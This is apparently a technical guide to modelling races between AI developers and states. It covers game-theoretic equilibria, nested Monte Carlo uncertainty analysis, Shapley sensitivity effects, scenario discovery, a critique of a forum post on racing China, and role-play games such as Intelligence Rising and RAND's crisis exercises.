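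If the payoffs are estimates, a small error at a late position can change the first move. Suppose the follower has overtaken the leader and has one stage left, while the leader has two. The overtaken leader expects a payoff of 59.375 if it stays Careful and 59.2 if it goes Fast. With 10,000 runs per option, the estimates put these options in the wrong order about a third of the time. When that happens, the overtaken leader goes Fast in the computed solution, which makes overtaking less attractive to the follower. The follower's best opening move then changes to Fast, and the forecast risk roughly doubles, from 6.6 to 13.0 percent.

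Larger races have too many positions to solve one by one, so simulated look-ahead evaluates only the current position. For each available move, the program simulates the rest of the race many times, using a default strategy for all later moves, and picks the move with the highest average payoff.

The result depends on the default strategy. Suppose the default is that nobody changes speed after the opening move. With more runs, the estimates for the follower's first move approach 62.34 for Careful and 62.94 for Fast, so the program picks Fast. If both players respond optimally later on, the correct values are 62.9 for Careful and 61.2 for Fast, so Careful is the better choice. More runs would reduce the sampling error, but the program would still pick Fast.

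The economists Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire proposed another approach in 2001 for models of industries with very many possible positions. Their stochastic algorithm learns the values of positions along simulated paths. Applied to a race, it works roughly as follows:

1. The program stores an initial guess of what each position is worth to each player.
2. At the current position, each player makes the move that looks best according to the stored values.
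3. The program draws the next breakthrough at random and moves to the new position.
4. It adjusts the old position's stored value towards the value of the new position, by a smaller amount each time it returns to the same position.
5. When somebody wins, it starts a new race and keeps the stored values.

This saves time because the program concentrates on positions the players actually reach. But it learns little about rarely visited positions, and a few unlucky draws can make it abandon a good move. Setting the initial values too high reduces this problem because the program then favors moves it hasn't tried.

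Reacting to a rival can also limit a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that develop a dangerous technology until they choose to stop permanently. Eventually the danger is so great that a firm would stop even if its rival's technology advanced no further. If one firm stops at this point, the other has no reason to continue. Each firm can foresee this, so the firms never develop the technology past this point in equilibrium.

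In one of their examples, this point comes when

*β* + *γ*/2 = *λ*₀e^(*κt*),

where *β* is the rate at which the prize grows with a firm's own technology, *γ* measures how strongly a technological lead raises its share of the prize, and the right-hand side is the risk of disaster per unit of time at technology level *t*. With *β* = 0.3, *λ*₀ = 0.2 and *κ* = 0.4, the limit is 1.0 if a lead does not affect the firms' shares and 3.5 if *γ* is 1. Stronger competition allows the technology to go further, but there is still a limit.

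Some races have several equilibria, even when strategies depend only on the current position. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, pacing (slowing down to let safety research catch up) is the only one when the risk is high, and both are equilibria in between. A program that stops at the first equilibrium it finds may report only one of them, and which one may depend on the program's starting values.

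### Strategies that spread by imitation

Evolutionary models are one way to choose between equilibria. They assume a population of players who use different strategies and tend to copy whoever earns more. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) builds a payoff table from simulated play and uses an evolutionary model to rank the strategies.

The Anh Han and colleagues have developed a series of evolutionary models of AI races. In one of them, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), developers are always safe or always unsafe. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast, but with probability *r* a disaster wipes out everything they have earned. In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any earlier income, so the table below counts only the prize. Payoffs are per round, in units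 of the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | ½ | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − *r*)*s* | (1 − *r*)*s*/2 |

When *r* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, developers earn more if everyone is safe than if everyone is unsafe. But imitation favours the strategy that earns more against a population split evenly between safe and unsafe developers, and safety does so only when *r* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When *r* is between them, unsafe development spreads even though every developer would earn more if all were safe.

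When the probability of disaster is between 67 and 78 percent, equilibrium analysis alone doesn't determine which outcome to expect, because everyone being safe and everyone being unsafe are both equilibria. Imitation leads to the unsafe one. The same reasoning applies to RAND's game with a shared cost of 3. Against a rival that is equally likely to be careful or to accelerate, a careful country has an expected payoff of 3.7 and an accelerating country has one of 3.8. Imitation would therefore favour acceleration, although both countries would be better off if both were careful.

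In a very long race, the final prize adds little to what developers earn each round. If the risk of disaster is also low, safe development may spread even though developers would earn more by being unsafe. This comparison leaves out any harm to the public.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also simulate developers who compete only with their neighbours in a network. On a regular grid, the results hardly change. In networks where a few developers have far more connections than the rest, unsafe development becomes much less common at almost all the settings they tried. They suggest that regulators could influence the whole population by targeting a few developers.

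Imitation is a plausible assumption for a market where many companies release products repeatedly and can see what works for others. It is less convincing for a single race between two states, because neither can watch many earlier races and copy the winners.

### What the players know about the draws

A program should let each player's strategy depend only on what the player knows when it moves. It breaks this rule if it draws all the random numbers for a run and then finds each player's best move for that run. In the original worked example, a follower with this foresight would go Fast only in the 16 percent of races where extra speed turns a loss into a win, and the reported risk of catastrophe would be 7.4 percent instead of 12.1 percent.

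Giving players more information can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reached this conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice* with a model of *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

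If no team knows any capability, including its own, all choose the same level of safety. Cutting safety by a small amount *d* raises a team's chance of winning by *d*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the gain is *dse*/*μ*. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*, so the cost is *d*/*n*. The two are equal when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

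and teams choose full safety if this exceeds 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety to improve their chances of winning. If teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader cuts safety when a rival is close behind. The paper's formulas give the resulting risk of disaster in each case for two teams.

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
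|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but sharing information about rivals does not always increase the risk. With enmity of 0.5 and *μ* below about 1.67, the race is safer if both teams know both capabilities than if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that danger rises with what teams know about each other, but they note this exception for low enmity and low capability in the paper.

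In their model, once the teams have their capabilities and have chosen their safety levels, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for two states. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and the logistic formula that Roussel and colleagues use, with *m* in place of 1/*σ*, converts a lead in performance into a chance of winning. A higher *m* makes a lead more decisive. When *m* is 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

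When information is public in this model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but close rivals cut safety to get ahead. When leads are very decisive, the second effect can outweigh the first, making public information riskier than private information. When luck matters more, close rivals have less reason to cut safety, because a small cut does little to help them win. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes the safer of the two when *m* falls below 6. Risk is still lowest when states don't know even their own capabilities, though few real developers are in that position.

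Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rapidly built up its own force. When it learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model, but it is one of a few examples chosen to illustrate the argument and does not show how often secrecy leads to a race.

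These models deal with information about capabilities, and the players choose their safety levels only once. If players can react to each other, it also matters how quickly they learn what their rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm discover that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped alone would fall behind and remain exposed to the danger until its rival noticed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a similar conclusion about hidden capabilities. Pacing is harder to sustain the longer a firm can conceal its progress, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

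But faster detection does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. If the firms trust each other moderately, faster detection means each loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. This can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately, and it returns only when detection becomes even faster.

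## Separating chance within the race from uncertainty about the model

So far, the worked example has assumed that going Fast multiplies a player's speed by exactly 1.5. A real modeller would have to guess this figure. If the program mixes uncertainty about the figure with chance within the race, nobody can tell from the results how much of the spread comes from each.

### The two-loop procedure

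Two nested loops keep them apart. The outer loop draws a value for every uncertain input, and the inner loop runs the race many times with those values fixed:

```
for draw = 1 to N:                       # outer loop: what the modeller doesn't know
    inputs = draw_inputs()
    strategies = solve_game(inputs)      # here the players know the inputs
    for run = 1 to n:                    # inner loop: luck within the race
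        catastrophe[run] = simulate_race(inputs, strategies)
    risk[draw] = mean(catastrophe)
```

Suppose going Fast multiplies speed by either 1.2 or 1.8, with equal probability, and both players know which. At 1.2, going Fast raises the follower's chance of winning from 31 to 38 percent, a multiple of 1.23. This is well below the 1.46 the follower needs against a Careful leader, so both players are Careful and the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent. At 1.8, going Fast raises the follower's chance to 55 percent, a multiple of 1.76, so the follower goes Fast. The leader then does better by going Fast too, and the risk is 20 percent.

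With 10,000 inner runs for each multiplier, the modeller can report a risk of 5 ± 0.4 percent if the multiplier is 1.2 and 20 ± 0.8 percent if it is 1.8. A program with a single loop that draws a new multiplier for every run would report 12.5 ± 0.6 percent. This correctly estimates the average risk, but the interval contains neither of the two risks the players could face.

If there are many outer draws, a graph is easier to read than a list. *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (2024) describes nested sampling in Dakota, an engineering simulation toolkit that can show the results as a probability box. For each possible outcome, the box gives a range of probabilities instead of a single probability. In the worked example, the leader's chance of ending with nothing is between 5 and 20 percent, and its chance of ending with 50 or less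 is between 35 and 45 percent.

### Why more inner runs do not narrow the range

The estimated risks vary between outer draws for two reasons, and their variances add up:

variance of estimated risks = variance of true risks + average of *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*,

where *r* is the true risk in a given draw and *n* is the number of inner runs. Only the last term depends on *n*.

| Inner runs per draw | Standard deviation of the estimated risks |
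|---|---|
| 100 | 8.2 points |
| 1,000 | 7.6 points |
| 10,000 | 7.5 points |
| Unlimited | 7.5 points |

The remaining 7.5 points come from not knowing the multiplier, and only evidence about the multiplier can reduce them. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (Xie, Nelson and Barton, 2020) makes the same point about simulations whose inputs come from real-world data. It estimates how much of the total error comes from the inputs, so the modeller can judge whether further runs are worth the computing time. The method bootstraps the original data, but for many inputs to an AI race there is only expert opinion, and the outer loop then draws from whatever distribution the experts supply.

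Inner runs that share an outer draw are not independent evidence about the average. With ten outer draws of 1,000 runs each, the standard error of the average risk is 2.4 points, but treating all 10,000 runs as independent gives 0.3. If seven of the ten draws happen to be 1.8, the average comes out at 15.5 percent, however many runs each draw contains. With only two possible values, the modeller can avoid this by simulating one set of runs for each value and weighting the results by the values' probabilities.

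When there are too many input combinations for that, the modeller has to divide a fixed number of runs between the loops. *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators* (Kouye and Mazo, 2022) summarises earlier results on how to divide them. If the quantity of interest depends smoothly on the inner averages, the number of outer draws should grow with the two-thirds power of the total number of runs, and the number of inner runs per draw with the one-third power. For a million runs, that suggests about 10,000 draws of 100 runs each. If the dependence is less smooth, a more even split is safer, such as 1,000 draws of 1,000 runs each.

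### What the players know

The program above solves the game inside the outer loop, so the players always know the multiplier. Moving that line above the loop changes the model. The players now choose their strategies once, using payoffs averaged over both multipliers:

| Leader's choice | Follower's choice | Leader expects | Follower expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 80.16 | 62.34 |
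| Careful | Fast | 69.32 | 62.68 |
| Fast | Careful | 73.81 | 50.48 |
| Fast | Fast | 67.50 | 52.50 |

The leader chooses Careful whatever the follower does, and the follower gains 0.33 by choosing Fast. The risk is 10.8 percent if the multiplier is 1.2 and 13.3 percent if it is 1.8, an average of 12.0 percent.

This is close to the 12.5 percent from the case where both players know, and to the 12.1 percent from a multiplier fixed at 1.5. The players' knowledge still changes how they act, even though the averages barely differ. In one case the players either both hold back or both rush, and in the other only the follower ever rushes. The averages are similar only because of the numbers in this example, as two further cases show.

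| Who knows the multiplier | Risk at 1.2 | Risk at 1.8 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Neither player | 10.8% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Only the follower | 5% | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Only the leader | 10.8% | 20% | 15.4% |

When only the follower knows the multiplier, it goes Fast only if the multiplier is 1.8, and the leader stays Careful because it can't tell when the follower will go Fast. When only the leader knows the multiplier, the follower always goes Fast, and the leader does too if the multiplier is 1.8.

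The modeller's own uncertainty is the same in all four rows, so a description of a race model should include what the players know as well as what the modeller knows. Modellers can easily get the players' knowledge wrong by accident. They usually add input uncertainty to a finished program by wrapping a loop around the whole program, which gives every player perfect knowledge of inputs that the modeller had to guess.

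### Which inputs matter most

With several uncertain inputs, the modeller will want to know which of them causes most of the spread. The standard method divides up the variance of the result. If *Y* is the result and *X* one of the inputs, the first-order share of *X* is

Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*),

the variance of the average result as *X* changes, divided by the total variance. The total share also counts the effects that *X* has only in combination with other inputs. It equals the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the modeller knew every input except *X*.

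Suppose that losing to a safe winner is worth either 50 or 80, again with equal probability, and that the players know both inputs. The risk of catastrophe in each case is as follows:

| | Losing is worth 50 | Losing is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast multiplies speed by 1.2 | 5% | 5% |
| Fast multiplies speed by 1.8 | 20% | 5% |

Each input has a first-order share of one third and a total share of two thirds. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between them, because the players go Fast only if speed is effective and losing is painful. Varying one input at a time, starting from 1.2 and 80, would show no effect from either.

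Using too few inner runs biases these shares, because luck within the race inflates the total variance. Kouye and Mazo give a formula for the bias. In this example, a first-order share of 33 percent would come out at about 12 percent with 10 inner runs per draw, and at 28 percent with 100.

The shares also lose their meaning when the inputs are correlated. A technology that rewards speed may also let the winner pull far ahead, so a multiplier of 1.8 could tend to occur with a low value of losing. Suppose the pairs (1.8, 50) and (1.2, 80) each have a probability of 40 percent and the other two pairs 10 percent each. Each input then has a first-order share of 67 percent, and the two add up to 133 percent. The total share of each falls to 33 percent, because someone who knows one input now also knows a lot about the other.

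*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) studies Shapley effects, which avoid this problem. They divide the explained variance among the inputs using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners. The modeller imagines learning the inputs one after another, records how much explained variance each one adds, and averages over every possible order. With two inputs, each Shapley effect is the average of that input's first-order and total shares, which is 50 percent for each input in this example. Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 100 percent.

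Shapley effects do not show what causes what, however. If two inputs always move together and only one affects the race, each still gets half of their joint share. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that they are convenient to read as percentages but have limitations.

### Whether it is worth finding out

An input can cause most of the variance in a model's output and still be irrelevant to a decision. The value of information measures relevance directly, as the expected improvement in the decision's outcome from learning the input's value before deciding.

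Suppose a regulator can impose a rule that forces both players to be Careful, at a cost it considers as bad as 5 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Losing is worth 50 again. Both players know whether the multiplier is 1.2 or 1.8, but the regulator considers the two values equally likely. Without the rule, the average risk is 12.5 percent. With it, the risk is 5 percent and the cost adds the equivalent of 5 points, for a total of 10, so the regulator should adopt the rule. If it could learn the multiplier first, it would adopt the rule only at 1.8. The total would then be 5 at 1.2 and 10 at 1.8, or 7.5 on average. Learning the multiplier is therefore worth 2.5 points, and the regulator should not pay more than that for a study.

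If neither player knows the multiplier, a confidential study is worth nothing, even though the multiplier accounts for all of the variance in the risk. The risk without the rule is 10.8 or 13.3 percent, both above 10, so the regulator should adopt the rule whatever the study finds.

Publishing the study changes how the players act, because they read it too. At 1.2 they both choose Careful without being required to, so the rule is unnecessary and a public study is worth the full 2.5 points. Without a regulator to act on the study, publishing it raises the average risk from 12.0 to 12.5 percent.

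### Searching for the conditions under which a policy fails

All these calculations need a probability for each input value. *REDS* (2019) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where those probabilities are unknown or the people using the model disagree about them. One response is to look for the conditions under which a policy fails, without initially estimating how likely they are. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) did this for water management in California. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) presented software for it under the name "scenario discovery".

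The procedure has four steps:

1. The modeller chooses a policy and defines failure, for example a risk of catastrophe above 10 percent.
2. The program runs the model for thousands of input combinations spread across the plausible ranges.
3. It marks each combination as a success or a failure.
4. An algorithm looks for a simple region that contains most of the failures and few successes.

*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) calls such a region a "box", because it consists of a range for each of a few inputs. Modellers commonly judge a box by its coverage (the share of all failures that fall inside it), its density (the share of combinations inside it that fail), and how easy it is to understand.

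Suppose the policy in the worked example is to leave the players alone. The multiplier ranges from 1.0 to 1.8 and the value of losing from 0 to 100, and the players know both. The policy fails in about 38 percent of all combinations. It fails in 97 percent of the combinations with a multiplier above 1.3 and a value of losing below 50, and these account for 80 percent of all failures. The modeller can then tell a decision-maker that leaving the players alone is dangerous if speed makes a substantial difference and the loser gets less than half of what the winner gets.

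Coverage and density depend on the ranges the modeller chose. If the multiplier ranged up to 3 instead of 1.8, failures would be more common and this box would cover a smaller share of them. The percentages describe the sampled combinations and are not probabilities that the policy will fail.

### When to keep scenarios apart

Averaging over scenarios is reasonable if the weights rest on evidence and the decision depends only on the average. If experts disagree about the weights, the modeller can often report the weight at which the decision changes. When both players know the multiplier, the regulator's rule reduces risk by 15 points if the multiplier is 1.8 and by nothing if it is 1.2. The rule also has drawbacks equivalent to 5 points of risk, so it is worthwhile if the probability of 1.8 exceeds one third. Two experts who put that probability at 40 and 90 percent should therefore both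 support the rule.

The modeller should report the scenarios separately if they call for different preparations. A government that expects a risk of 12.5 percent might choose a half-measure that is unnecessary if both players are Careful and inadequate if both are Fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, advises decision-makers to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as "point estimates to optimize around". *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a forum post, proposes generating thousands of scenarios and looking for policies that work tolerably well in nearly all of them.

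Scenarios that differ in structure are the hardest to weight. An outer loop can switch between versions of a model, such as a race with 2 and 3 stages left and one with 4 and 6, but only between versions that someone has thought of. Simon (1999), in *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond*, applied four methods to data from one polluted site in the United States and got high-end health risks ranging from 2 to 33 in 10,000. The lowest came from a method that modeled how the contamination changed over time. Two of the other three methods separated variability from uncertainty, but this could not make up for leaving out those changes.

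Some forecasters correct for model uncertainty outside the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses Monte Carlo simulation to forecast when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. Some of its inputs are supported by evidence, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Eli Lifland, a co-author, moves his median date from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. He also moves his 90th-percentile date from 2062 to 2085. Past experience supports this kind of correction. When the group rebuilt its earlier model, the median for full coding automation moved by three to five years, more because of changes in the modelling than because of new evidence.

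### A model of whether to race China

niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Monte Carlo sampling to compare three options for the United States. It can race China to transformative AI, stand aside while China builds it, or stand aside and try to persuade China to join an international consortium. Extinction is worth 0, and a future in which the consortium succeeds is worth about 1. The other inputs are niplav's guesses, each with a distribution around it.

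| | Race, US first | Race, China first | No race, China builds | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of extinction | 10% | 20% | 15% | 2% |
| Average value if there is no extinction | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation of that value | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Average value overall | 0.855 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The arrival date for the United States comes from a mixture of two bell curves, one centred on 2035 with a weight of 70 percent and the other on 2060 with a weight of 30 percent. China's distribution is the same, shifted one year later. In each sample, the country with the earlier date wins.

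Racing has an average value of 0.754 and standing aside 0.722. Advocating a consortium is worth 0.748 if it has a 10 percent chance of success, slightly less than racing, and 0.774 if it has a 20 percent chance. niplav concludes that advocacy is better than racing if its chance of success is at least 20 percent. But niplav tests only these two probabilities, and the post's averages imply a break-even point of about one in eight.

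The program draws 100,000 samples, so the gap of 0.03 between racing and standing aside has a margin of error of about 0.003. All of this sampling is an outer loop over niplav's uncertainty about dates, extinction probabilities and values. There is no inner loop in which research succeeds or fails step by step, and the players don't choose anything. If the United States stands aside, China is certain to build transformative AI, about four years later than it otherwise would and with a somewhat lower risk.

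The guesses therefore determine the result. In the option of standing aside while China builds alone, about 91 percent of the variance comes from the value of a future led by China and 7 percent from the probability of extinction. Although extinction contributes much less of the variance, a small shift in the average of either input can reverse the ranking. Standing aside becomes the better choice if its average extinction probability is below about 11 percent instead of 15 percent, or if the average value of a future led by China without a race is above about 0.89 instead of 0.85.

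One commenter objected that the two arrival dates should not be independent. Separate draws can make the technology easy for one country and hard for the other in the same race, a problem niplav also mentions in the post. As a result, the United States wins only 53 percent of the races despite its lead. The commenter suggested setting China's date one year after the American date, give or take a year. The United States would then win 84 percent of races, and by the same averages racing would be worth about 0.82. niplav later reported that linking the dates made no perceptible difference, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation unless the link was much looser than the commenter proposed.

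Readers raised several other objections in the comments on *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*:

- **The post assumes its conclusion.** It says that safety does not depend much on effort, whereas critics of racing worry precisely that racers put in less effort. The author replied that the inputs do allow for this, since the risk is 5 points lower if China builds without a race and only 2 percent with a consortium.
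- **The rivals do not respond to each other.** If both countries would prefer a slower pace, they face something like a prisoner's dilemma, and China might slow down if the United States did. The author agreed and regretted not knowing how to model this.
- **Few people propose standing aside unconditionally.** Supporters of a treaty can call for one and keep racing until the other side signs. The author accepted that the analysis did not apply to them, and sketched an alternative in which negotiations end with China cheating, the United States cheating, both complying, or both racing. The author also warned that the equilibria of such a game could change drastically with small changes in the payoffs.
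- **A country with a large lead should spend it on safety.** The author conceded that a wider gap and earlier dates could reverse the answer.
- **So many arbitrary numbers give false precision.** One reader thought it would be enough to rank the possible futures. The author answered that a ranking contains no probabilities, and that comparing actions requires both probabilities and values.

The second objection is the most serious for a race model. The post compares two fixed courses of events, so it cannot show whether racing is an equilibrium or whether a conditional offer to slow down would be accepted.

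In a later comment, the author explained that the inputs were meant to reflect the median reader's view rather than the author's own. The same comment put the author's estimate of the probability of catastrophe at about 60 percent, mostly from races, and 45 percent without a race. If the 60 percent applies whichever country wins, racing is worth about 0.35 and standing aside about 0.47.

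## Letting people or language models choose the moves

niplav's two countries never respond to each other, and the players in the worked example can choose only between Careful and Fast. A modeller can lift both restrictions by asking people, or language models, to play the companies and governments. Dice or a program can still decide whether research succeeds, but the strategies no longer come from a calculation.

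### What players add and what they cost

Human players can think of moves that the modeller has not listed, which a computed strategy cannot include. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes free-form games in which players broke up technology companies, lured researchers away from rivals, spied on each other and interfered with the supply of AI hardware.

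Acting out a conflict may also predict decisions better than thinking about it. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which both experts and novices forecast decisions in a conflict poorly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that took on the roles and interacted came much closer to the actual decisions. Nobody can yet repeat this comparison for a race to AGI, because it requires conflicts whose outcome is known.

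The main drawback is that the modeller gets far fewer runs. A computer can simulate the worked example a million times in the time it takes to seat the players for one game. A game also reveals very little of each player's strategy, because the modeller sees only the moves the player made on one path, not the moves the player would have made if the dice had fallen differently. The modeller also can't replay the game with only one rule changed, because the same players would remember the first session, and new players would make different choices from the first turn, even with the same dice rolls.

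The facilitator also influences the result. In the free-form games, the facilitator decided how each action turned out, sometimes using a random number generator, so the outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. The players did some of the sampling themselves, and as a rule of thumb, about one in ten of their actions was supposed to be one to which they gave a 10 percent chance. This keeps a game from following only the most obvious course, but people are bad at choosing randomly, so modellers should not treat the frequency of unusual moves as a probability.

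### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as one of these free-form games and later acquired fixed rules for research. In the early structured version that Avin and colleagues describe, eight players run four organisations: the governments of the United States and China, and the companies Alphabet and Tencent. Each government has a president and a defence chief, and each company has a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. A turn has these steps:

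1. The players negotiate.
2. Each organisation divides its limited stock of AI "talent" between research, which leads to new technologies, and development, which turns them into products and capabilities. It can do either in public or in secret.
3. The players roll one die for each unit of talent on a project to find out whether it succeeds.
4. Success in research unlocks the next technologies on a "technology tree", a chart in which every advanced technology requires earlier ones.

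Players can also change how much talent each organisation has. A score called "world chaos" tracks global instability, including harm from AI.

These rules closely resemble a race with stages and constant arrival rates. Suppose that a project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. With *n* units of talent, its chance of success in a turn is

1 − (5/6)^*n*,

which is 17 percent for one unit and 52 percent for four. As in those races, a team can build up a lead only by completing stages, which here means moving along the tree.

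Long turns make ties common. If two teams each have four units of talent on the last technology, they both succeed in the deciding turn in 35 percent of races. If turns were a quarter as long and the teams worked at the same speed, that figure would be 9 percent.

One of the best-known findings from the game is that teams often reach radically transformative AI at the same time, which leaves several powers in possession of it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, reports this finding, drawing on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. In the free-form games, each turn covered one or two years, so some of the ties could result from the length of the turns rather than from anything the players did.

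The early versions alone were played at more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants. The designers aimed them at AI developers and policy professionals. Some participants knew little about the people whose roles they played, especially the heads of technology companies and AI laboratories.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that a race usually develops between the technology companies, which stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. Espionage and cyberattacks are widespread, and cooperation is hard to achieve. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The designers say this concern has grown over time, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Misinformation, bias and other problems tend to appear well before the most powerful systems.

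Part of this follows from the design. Avin and colleagues made talent scarce to create tension between players, so a race is unsurprising. Players' use of force against a leader is more informative, since no rule encourages it. But the patterns are based on what facilitators remember as typical, which is weaker evidence of frequency than a count of recorded games.

### Crisis games at RAND

RAND's Breakwater game also concerns the danger of an attack on the leader. In Root's model of the United States and China, sabotage is an equilibrium derived from assumed payoffs, while RAND uses Breakwater to examine when people in those positions would resort to it. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists three questions: when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow its rival, how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect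 its behaviour and tolerance for risk, and what makes the competition more or less stable as it unfolds. RAND has only begun to play the game and presents its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses, not as estimates of how likely an attack is.

An earlier RAND game, Tsunami, covers the period in which states develop and deploy AGI. Players act as national leaders who have to bring AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) draws lessons about how nations might behave and how to design such games.

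RAND has played a third series, Infinite Potential, far more often. Each two-hour session presents officials, researchers and industry leaders with a crisis involving AGI. Girven, writing for RAND, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, an average of about 13 players per session. In one scenario, which RAND ran four times with different participants, the players advise the president during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin.

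Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players' recommendations in another scenario depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who believed that AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. A race model that gives both players the same known prize omits this disagreement, but a modeller could represent it by drawing each player's belief about the prize separately.

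Girven says that the goal of the series is preparedness and not prediction, and the number of sessions supports that choice.

### What a small number of games can show

An outcome with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of never occurring in *n* independent games. If *p* is 10 percent, the outcome is absent from 30 games about 4 percent of the time. Thirty games without a military strike are therefore weak evidence that strikes are rare. The section on repeated runs gives 3/*n* as the approximate 95 percent upper limit on the probability of an outcome that never occurred. That approximation is too high when there are few games, so the table uses the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

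| Independent games without the outcome | Upper 95% limit on its probability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 43 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

By the same calculation, an outcome that occurs in all four sessions of a scenario may have a probability as low as 47 percent.

Comparing two versions of a game takes even more sessions. Suppose a verification agreement cuts the share of sessions with a military strike from 50 to 30 percent. The modeller needs about 93 sessions with the agreement and 93 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. With 20 of each, the chance is only about one in four.

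These figures assume independent games, and games with the same facilitator usually are not. If each facilitator runs *m* of the *n* games, and outcomes under the same facilitator have a correlation of *ρ*, the games are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Thirty games by three facilitators, with a correlation of 0.2, are worth about 11.

Role-play does help with structural uncertainty, however, because one game is enough to show that a move is possible and that somebody in the role would think of it. If a player acting as a government bombs a rival's data centre, a modeller can add that move to the list of strategies and simulate its consequences thousands of times.

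### An experiment with 340 people

A simpler game allows many more observations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Participants played the company race from the first section in pairs. An Unsafe move advances a player half a step further than a Safe move, and the race ends at random after at least five rounds. In each round, players earn 1 each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If only one chooses Unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. The final prize of 100 was worth £2 to the participant.

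The winner's risk of losing all its earnings equals the share of its moves that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk. That maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The expected payoff of a player who always makes the same move can be calculated exactly.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, rival always Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
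| Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, rival always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

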